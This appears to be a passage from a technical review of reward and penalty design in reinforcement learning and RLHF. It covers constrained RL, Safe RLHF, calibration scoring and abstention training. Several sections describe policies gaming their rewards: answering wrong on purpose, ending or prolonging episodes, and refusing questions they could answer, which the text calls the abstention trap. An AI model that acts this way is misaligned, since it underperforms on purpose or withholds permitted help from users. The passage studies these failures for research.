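| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gate (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The scores are averages over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law. Hard gating did worse than leaving out the dependencies. To see why, Lv and colleagues had people label 300 cases in which one criterion depended on another. Where the prerequisite really held, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit the response deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

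This seems to conflict with CARE, where the stricter rule helped. The number and reliability of the gates may explain the difference. CARE adds constraints only after finding an exploit, and its judge almost always agrees with people. Lv and colleagues' medical rubrics have about 11 dependencies each, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, does the scoring, so there are many chances for a scoring mistake to trigger a hard gate.

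Even a good judge makes mistakes, and a veto can turn a single mistake into a lost reward. Yu and colleagues' trained judge scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses. If each of five vetoes has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a response that should pass them all loses its entire reward 23% of the time.

Strict rules can also leave the policy nothing to learn from. If a response has to meet ten criteria and meets each one 75% of the time independently, it meets all ten only 5.6% of the time. In 63% of groups of eight responses, every response scores zero, so GRPO gets no signal. When ProRubric merged all the criteria groups into one, 63% to 66% of response groups did receive identical rewards. Appropriateness held up at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

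A veto also gives the policy no incentive to stop at one violation. Once an agent has broken a constraint, it gets zero whether it then behaves well or breaks five more. A clipped sum has the same problem once the total falls below zero. The partial penalty of Loye and colleagues is better in this respect because an agent that has chosen a forbidden tool can still lose credit for unsafe arguments or a harmful response, although a second forbidden tool may not lower its score further.

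## Fixed safety costs and penalties that grow until a limit is met

A veto works when a judge can see the violation in the response. Often an action only makes harm more or less likely, and a fixed penalty then sets a price on risk. If an action gains $g$ points and causes a harm with probability $p$, and the harm carries a penalty of $C$, the action pays on average whenever

$$p < \frac{g}{C}.$$

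Suppose a medical assistant earns 1 extra point for naming a dose at once instead of first asking what other medicines the patient takes, and loses 50 points if the dose is dangerous. The policy scores higher by skipping the question as long as fewer than one in 50 of these doses is dangerous. Every finite penalty has a break-even rate like this.

### Crash penalties in driving research

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked it out for self-driving cars. They studied the reward functions of ten published projects, nine of which allowed the calculation. For each one they estimated the total reward $G$ of a trip that arrives, a trip that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. The break-even probability of arriving, $p$, solves

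$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash, so

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)\times \text{trip length in km}.$$

One project trained a car to cross intersections. The reward was 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Arriving scores about 0.8, staying parked until time runs out scores −1 and crashing scores −10.1. Crossing and staying parked therefore have the same expected score when the probability of arriving is $p=0.835$, or five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 km.

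The most cautious of the nine reward functions had a penalty with no upper limit, $1000(v^2+0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed at impact in metres per second. At the car's average speed, that is about 2,300 points. But waiting also lost points, and trips were only 40 metres long, so a policy that crashed once every 1.02 km would still score as well as a parked car. That is more than 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16 to 17.

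The other seven reward functions had no break-even rate, because crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. One gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a collision that wrecked the car. Another came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

The kilometre figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but no plausible change to them would close a 2,000-fold gap. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to require even the drunk teenagers' level of safety, roughly one crash in 2,000 km. Nobody seems to have based the lower figures on an acceptable crash rate. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

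Small penalties for waiting can also add up to more than the penalty for a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that is blocked by an obstacle and loses less by hitting it than by waiting. One of the projects that Knox and colleagues studied subtracted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so ten seconds of waiting lost as much as a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise flat collision penalties for penalising a slow scrape as much as a fast collision with a pedestrian.

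Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at a level that reflects acceptable real-world risk, starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the policy improves. A beginner crashes often, so under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that it is too unsafe to drive and never move again. This is a common defence of lenient penalties, but any fixed weight is a poor compromise, since one that lets a beginner practise will hardly restrain a skilled driver. Knox and colleagues add that developers can avoid the early-learning problem by starting from a better policy.

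### Letting the penalty weight rise

Constrained RL automates the increase. The designer sets a limit on harm, and training searches for the penalty weight that enforces it. If $J_R$ is the policy's average reward, $J_C$ its average cost and $d$ the limit, the goal is to maximise $J_R$ subject to $J_C \le d$. The usual method works with the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

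The policy's updates raise $\mathcal{L}$, and the updates to the multiplier $\lambda$ lower it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Suppose each violation costs 1, the limit is one violation per 100 responses and the policy commits five per 100. With $\alpha=1$, the multiplier rises by 0.04 at each update. If a violation gains the policy 5 points, the multiplier passes 5 after about 125 updates. The multiplier has no upper bound, although no single violation costs more than 1.

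If the cost is capped, all violations beyond the cap receive the same penalty, even when the weight is unbounded. The cap also lowers the measured average cost, so the multiplier may stop rising while the real harm is still above the limit.

GRPO's normalisation bounds the advantages, so if a developer subtracts the cost times a multiplier $\lambda$ from the reward before normalising, increasing $\lambda$ soon stops having any effect. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots that follow spoken or written instructions, normalises rewards and costs separately and applies the multiplier afterwards, so increasing it continues to have an effect. However, if a group contains only one violation, normalising the costs still hides how severe it was.

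A learned critic can also influence the multiplier directly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a term to the multiplier's update based on a vision-language model's rating of how closely camera images match a description of danger. The multiplier stops changing when this term cancels the rest of the update, so a model that persistently overrates danger tightens the effective limit, and one that underrates it loosens the limit.

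Some methods cap the multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it between zero and a fixed maximum when training language models to be safe. If that maximum is below the constraint's shadow price, the multiplier reaches it while the policy is still over the limit, and the penalty then has the same weakness as a fixed one.

### Using up the budget

A limit on cost allows some violations. While a policy's cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, and violations that had stopped being worthwhile may become worthwhile again. P3O's hinge penalty is likewise zero below the limit. If violations help with the task, the best policy therefore commits as many as the limit allows.

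Zhang and colleagues found this in their 2022 tests of P3O. In AntCircle, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. In PointGather, an agent collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The comparison included PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, as well as CPO and FOCOPS, which build the limit into each policy update. The figures are averages over five runs.

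| Method | AntCircle: reward | Cost (limit 50) | PointGather: reward | Cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| PPO with multiplier | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |

P3O earned the most reward and ended close to both limits. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one if the limit is the level of harm the designer accepts. If the designer instead sets a loose limit and hopes the policy will stay well below it, a better optimiser will end up closer to the limit than the designer wanted. The multiplier method reached little more than half the limit in AntCircle, but its learning curves fluctuated the most, and Zhang and colleagues found it sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. CPO exceeded both limits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also reports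 that multiplier methods enforced limits more consistently than CPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier to language models. Its models are several generations old, but later work still builds on the method. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores, which are higher for worse harms, and harmless responses negative scores.

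The safety labels matter because comparisons alone have no zero point. Without one, a program can't determine whether the policy is over the limit, so it can't adjust the multiplier. The comparisons matter too, because harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the log-odds of a plain safety classifier as the cost. This supports training a critic on degrees of harm instead of relying on a classifier's confidence.

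Their multiplier update works on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(J_C - d).$$

The multiplier's growth accelerates because $\lambda_k$ also appears on the right-hand side. With the step size of 0.04 from their later rounds and an average cost stuck one point above the limit, the multiplier would take 13 updates to double from 1 and pass 100 by the 27th. They divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep the policy's updates from exploding as well. At $\lambda=9$, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost has a weight of 0.9. The cost can therefore outweigh the reward by any factor without making the updates larger.

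Over three rounds, each with new preference data, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. The multiplier alone can't explain these improvements, because from the second round researchers also attacked the model with prompts meant to expose its weaknesses and added those prompts to training.

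A comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained with seven weights from 0.01 to 100 and had GPT-4 judge the results against Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Only weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the multiplier did.

This is a little surprising, because in simple constrained problems some fixed weight gives the same best policy as the multiplier. One explanation is that seven weights are a coarse search, which may have missed the right one. Another is that a changing weight helps during training, by penalizing harm heavily while the policy is unsafe and less afterwards. A weight that is right at the end of training may not lead the policy there if it stays fixed throughout.

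Later papers disagree about whether the penalty weight needs to change. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update to models that also read images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, and so does *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which acknowledges that with fixed multipliers it no longer solves a constrained problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward and cost during text generation.

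### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues first stated their goal as $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every response $y$ the policy might give. They replaced this with a limit on the average of $C$ because RL has no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of every possible response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for using an average.

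The three policies below have the same average cost per response, so any limit on that average permits all three or none.

| Policy | Average cost | Responses with a cost | Average of worst 1% | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0.1 on every response | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of 10 on one in 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of 100 on one in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

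In Safe RLHF, harmless responses have negative costs, so they can also offset harmful ones. In the second and third rounds, the average cost had to stay below −3. A policy with a cost of −6 on 80% of its responses and +9 on the other 20% just meets that limit, although a fifth of its responses are harmful. The final model's low harm rate shows that training didn't produce such a policy, but the limit allowed it. Setting negative costs to zero before averaging would prevent this offsetting.

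An agent that acts over many steps may not know how much harm it has already done. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power-grid control, includes a method called Sauté PPO that adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. The agent can then learn to act more carefully after a mistake that uses up much of the budget, which it couldn't do from an average over many episodes.

### Limits on the worst cases

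A designer can instead limit the average of the worst outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Only the first policy in the table meets a limit of 5 on the worst 1%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 version of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst share $\alpha$ of responses to each prompt. The size of the share matters because the second and third policies have the same average over the worst 1%, but over the worst 0.1% the second averages 10 and the third averages 100. Limits on the worst outcomes also need far more data. In a sample of 1,000 responses, the third policy looks harmless 37% of the time. These limits also rely on the critic's most extreme scores, which are often its least accurate.

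Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new policy would have a lower cost at every rank, so that its worst 1% beats the reference model's worst 1%, its median beats the reference's median, and so on. No average can hide a bad tail under this standard. Since it is hard to train on directly, they use

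$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses stay below, and $\kappa$ is the improvement required.

The hinge in this formula weakens it, because ranks at which the new policy is worse count as zero instead of offsetting those at which it is better. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 1 on every response, while the new policy has a cost of 0 on 99% of responses and 1,000 on the rest. The average cost has risen from 1 to 10, but the formula gives an improvement of 0.99. An ordinary limit on the average would have caught this, as would the paper's weighted version if it put all the weight on the worst 1%. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, the method made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and stayed competitive on helpfulness. Nothing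 suggests that their policies exploited the weakness in the formula.

Another successor, HC-RLHF (2025), requires high confidence that the average cost meets the limit. This guards against unlucky samples when estimating the average, but rare, severe harms can still occur while the average meets the limit.

### Limiting the reward itself

The same method can keep a policy from over-optimizing a reward model's score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. They used a separate average of text-quality measures as a substitute for human judgement. As training raised either score, this average first rose and then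 fell, and they call the turning point the proxy point.

Their best methods make staying close to the original model the main goal and treat the scores as constraints. One requires each score to reach at least its proxy point, and the other requires each score to equal it. In the second method the multiplier can become negative, so the policy loses reward for overshooting, whereas a ceiling on the score would only stop rewarding further increases.

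Both methods beat PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO ten runs to find good weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. The exact version also held up better when they trained it three times as long. But the thresholds had to be accurate. Quality leveled off sooner when they were set 10% lower, and the policy went past the useful range when they were set 10% higher. Finding them required the true quality measure, which a developer with only a reward model lacks.

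For stability, they also passed the multipliers through a sigmoid, which bounds the penalty. With two constraints, the main goal of staying close to the original model has a weight of $2-\sigma(\mu_1)-\sigma(\mu_2)$, and each score has a weight of $\sigma(\mu_i)$. If one score is far below its threshold and the other is well above, the weights of the first score and the main goal both approach 1. The first score can't outweigh the main goal, however long it stays below its threshold. The policies still roughly reached their thresholds, so the bound did no visible harm here.

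A policy trained to reach a minimum average score with the smallest possible divergence can get most of the extra score from a few rare responses, which is the hack in the heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues. This experiment was largely protected from that hack because the overlap score can't exceed 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the method with a reward model built from a language model. If that model's scores have no upper limit, the developer would need to cap each response's score before averaging.

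## When large or unbounded penalties teach avoidance

Removing the cap from a penalty discourages severe violations, but it also lowers the expected reward of every risky attempt. A policy can reduce its penalty by doing the task well or by avoiding situations where it might be penalised, for example by failing on purpose, ending the episode early or refusing to answer. These exploits are separate from the instability that extreme scores can cause in value networks, and they can appear even when training is stable.

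### Failing on purpose

The clearest proof comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained language models to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. A right answer earned 1 point, and a penalty grew with the gap between the confidence and the outcome. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the two penalties they compared are

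$$S_{\text{Brier}} = (q-c)^2, \qquad S_{\log} = -c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q).$$

The Brier and log penalties are both proper scoring rules, so a model minimises its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the log penalty has no limit. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence gets a log penalty of 6.9, so the log rule seems to discourage overconfidence more strongly.

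Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model honestly states $q=p$. Its average reward, including the point for a right answer, is

$$\text{Brier: } p^2, \qquad \text{log: } p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Chance of being right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Log | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

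A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under both the Brier and log rules. Under the Brier rule, an honest attempt with a nonzero chance $p$ of success earns more than that. Under the log rule, an honest attempt earns less than 0 when $p$ is below about 0.65, so a model that would be right 60% of the time does better by answering wrong on purpose. Below $p=0.27$, the log-rule reward also rises as $p$ falls, so even small training steps push the model toward wrong answers.

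Damani and colleagues prove a general version. Let a right answer earn $\lambda$ points and let $S(q,c)$ be any proper penalty. A more accurate answer never earns less than a less accurate one exactly when

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda \quad\text{for all } p.$$

The left side is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong after stating confidence $p$. For the Brier rule it equals $1-2p$, so a reward of one point for a right answer is enough to offset it. For the log rule it equals $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite reward can always offset it. A larger reward still shrinks the problem. At $\lambda=5$, failing on purpose is better only when an attempt has less than about a 2% chance of success. Capping the stated confidence can remove the problem. If the model may only state confidences between 1% and 99%, the extra penalty can't exceed 4.6,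 so a reward of 4.6 points restores the incentive to be right.

The theorem covers any bounded proper rule if the reward for being right is large enough. Without that reward, even the Brier rule fails, because an honest answer has an expected score of $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it is right. This score is highest when the model is always right or always wrong, and being always wrong is much easier. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier penalty alone, the policy gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

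The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 |

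Adding the Brier penalty removed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other datasets, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high.

The log penalty did slightly worse than the Brier penalty on HotpotQA, but it didn't cause the collapse that the formula allows. It did cause a collapse in a toy task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The model could also answer −1 with zero confidence. Under the log rule it learned to do this almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34.4% under the Brier rule. Damani and colleagues think the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy prompt also explicitly described this way of avoiding the penalty, whereas on HotpotQA the policy would have had to discover it by sampling.

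*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) recommends a lower bound on scores for human forecasters too. In a training app, an unlimited loss on one very bad prediction could make the rest of a player's score irrelevant.

### Ending early and lingering

In tasks with many steps, a policy can also avoid penalties by ending the episode. Small penalties at every step can add up to more than the capped penalty for a crash, as with the blocked car that lost less by hitting an obstacle than by waiting. Constant positive rewards instead encourage a policy to prolong the episode. An agent that earns 0.1 points per step and would get 5 for finishing scores higher the longer it delays the finish.

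A learned critic can introduce either bias without the designer intending it. Adversarial imitation learning, for example, trains a policy to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action in a given situation came from the expert rather than the policy, and one of several formulas turns $D$ into a reward. In the table, $h$ is the log-odds, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$.

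| Reward | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Never negative, no upper limit |
| $\ln D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Never positive, no lower limit |
| $h$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | None |
| $-h\,e^{h}$ | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | At most 0.37, no lower limit |

The first two curves also appear in GAN training, where the generator learns from their slope. Here the policy receives their value as its reward, so the sign matters. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that standard implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. With $-\ln(1-D)$, continuing is therefore always at least as good as stopping, however badly the policy imitates the expert, whereas with $\ln D$ every further step lowers the total reward. The log-odds $h$ can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator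 easily distinguishes the policy's actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the policy often learns to end the episode.

An example with two states and a goal illustrates lingering. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives $D=0.5$ for the step from 1 to 2, $D=2/3$ for the step to the goal and $D=0$ for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount of 1% per step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the step back as wrong, but the lowest reward it can give is zero, so the policy gains by taking the detour and collecting 0.69 twice.

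In some tasks this bias looks like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant $D=0.5$ in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping without falling. The policy saw no demonstrations and earned a reward of 0.69 for every step, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

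They fix this by having the discriminator also score the state after the episode ends, so that stopping gets a learned reward instead of zero. If the expert finishes early, finishing becomes valuable. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the formulas much more broadly, training over 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. In five of the tasks, longer episodes went with better behaviour because falling over or dropping an object ended the episode. On those tasks, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas when there was no learned reward for stopping. The advantage disappeared when such a reward was added, so most of it had come from the sign of the reward.

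The formula $-h\,e^{h}$ did far worse than the others in Orsini and colleagues' first experiment. Its positive rewards can't exceed 0.37, but its penalties grow exponentially with $h$. Clipping rewards with large absolute values helped this formula significantly and did little for the others. The researchers suspect that the extreme values caused its poor performance.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that the learned reward for stopping doesn't handle tasks that can end in several ways, only some of them successful. If the discriminator treats every ending as the same state, it can't give failure a lower reward than success.

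### The confidence at which answering pays

A language model that answers a question can avoid a penalty for errors by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes choosing the penalty so that this pays exactly when the model is too unsure. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then gains on average when

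$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t.$$

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. An unbounded penalty would make answering worthwhile only at certainty. Choosing the size of the penalty therefore means deciding how much abstention is wanted, and a policy that abstains often under a penalty of 9 may be doing what the designer intended.

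The required confidence rises further when the critic rejects some correct answers. If it rejects a share $e$ of them, answering is worthwhile only when $p(1-e)>t$. At $t=0.75$, rejecting a fifth of correct answers raises the required confidence to 94%, and rejecting a quarter means that answering is never worthwhile.

Stating such a rule in the prompt has had little effect on many models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that frontier models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and they rarely abstained even at a stated penalty of 100. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With $t=0.75$ in the prompt, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With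 that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9, and with it the penalty for an error, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

Training has more effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a different fixed penalty in each run. Models trained with larger penalties made fewer errors and were more accurate on the puzzles they did answer.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to train one model to follow many thresholds. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. At threshold $t$, a right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one lost $t$ and abstaining earned 0, which is the same rule on a different scale. They also trained a separate selector to decide which of the original, unchanged model's answers to show.

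| System | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| RL with a fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| RL with a penalty that follows the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

These results are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. RL removed most of the bad guesses, but the resulting policy scored barely higher than a policy that never answers. The differences between the RL methods varied so much from run to run that they may be due to chance. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, every system scored lower than a policy that never answers.

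Terven and colleagues identify one reason a policy might learn little from a varying penalty. If all the sampled responses to a question are answers, raising $t$ lowers every reward equally and cancels out of the advantages, so the policy can learn from the threshold only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions. They also found that their exact-match grader rejected some valid answers, which raises the effective threshold as described above.

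### Refusing questions the model can answer

A policy can also refuse far more than its penalty justifies. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *KARL* when they trained two models with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. The reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The last column scores the results the same way, in points per 100 questions.

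| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Correctness only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
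| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Trained with the penalty, Qwen abstained on 83% of questions and gave a third as many right answers as when it was trained on correctness alone. Gao and colleagues call this an abstention trap. In one Llama run with small batches, the policy abstained on every question, so all its rewards were equal and it stopped learning.

Some of this abstention is a correct response to the reward. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the threshold for answering at 50%, and both untrained models were right less often than that. The Qwen policy that abstained on 83% of questions scored higher on this reward than KARL. The rest of the abstention loses reward, because a policy that could recognise which questions it could answer would have scored much higher than either.

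Gao and colleagues attribute the trap to groups of sampled responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in these groups, and early in training such groups outnumber those that contain both a right answer and an abstention. KARL therefore rewards abstaining only when none of the sampled responses is right, and otherwise penalises it as much as an error. It also begins by training the policy on half the data with a reward for correctness alone, so that the policy learns what it can answer before it learns to abstain.

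Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how abstention spreads from hard questions to easy ones. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the probability that the policy answers, $v_0$ the starting value of $v$ and $m$ the average score for answering. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the gradient for $v$ is

$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

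If answering every question would lose points on average, training lowers $v$. Questions share the model's parameters, so answering becomes less likely on easy questions too. As $\sigma(v)$ approaches zero, so does the factor in front, which weakens the reward for answering easy questions and the KL penalty's pull back to the reference model by the same proportion. The KL penalty can't prevent total abstention, because total abstention is not far from the reference model. If that model answers 88% of questions, refusing them all adds a divergence of 2.1 nats, a penalty of 0.02 points at $\beta=0.01$. Average reward rises toward zero throughout, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

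They confirmed this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions for which answering every question lost points overall. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs.

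A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. The model refused almost everything for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean was 0.65.

### How far the size of the penalty explains over-refusal

A fixed safety penalty sets the same kind of threshold for refusals. If a helpful reply earns 1 point, a harmful reply loses $C$ and a refusal earns 0, the policy should refuse requests with more than a 10% chance of harm at $C=9$, and those with more than a 1% chance at $C=99$. A heavy penalty also magnifies the effect of the critic's false alarms. If the critic wrongly flags 2% of good replies, then at $C=99$ a reply to a harmless request loses 1 point on average, and the policy does best by refusing everything. This problem comes entirely from the size of the penalty. The coding policy that stopped submitting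 code under a heavily weighted detector had a similar problem.

The size of the penalty explains much less of the refusals that Che and colleagues measured. A model that is right 94% of the time should answer under any penalty below about 15. Their control still penalized errors on easy questions, and the policy kept answering those questions. In the KARL experiments, a penalty of only 1 produced heavy abstention. The penalty has to be large enough that answering every question loses points on average, but beyond that point, the mix of questions and the parameters those questions share determine how far refusal spreads.

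GRPO further weakens the link between penalty size and avoidance. Che and colleagues show that once the model rarely answers, a group of responses usually contains at most one answer, and normalisation makes that answer's advantage equally large whether it is right or wrong. Every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1, so increasing it doesn't make the policy more cautious. If a designer sets the penalty at 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is more than 82% confident, training still pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

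These experiments concern factual questions, so the claim that refusals of dangerous requests spread in the same way is an inference. The mechanism requires only that refusals earn zero reward, that parameters are shared across requests, and that replies earn negative reward on average in the training mix. If it carries over, adding harmless requests to the mix should reduce over-refusal as effectively as lowering the penalty would, without reducing the penalty for harmful replies.

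Another remedy is to take the choice to abstain out of training. Che and colleagues required an answer and a confidence estimate for every question, trained the estimate with a Brier penalty, and applied the confidence threshold for abstaining only after training. They gave 2 points for a right answer because at 1 point the average reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of being right. That curve is flat near $p=0$, so it hardly rewards the first improvements on hard questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended up answering 98%.

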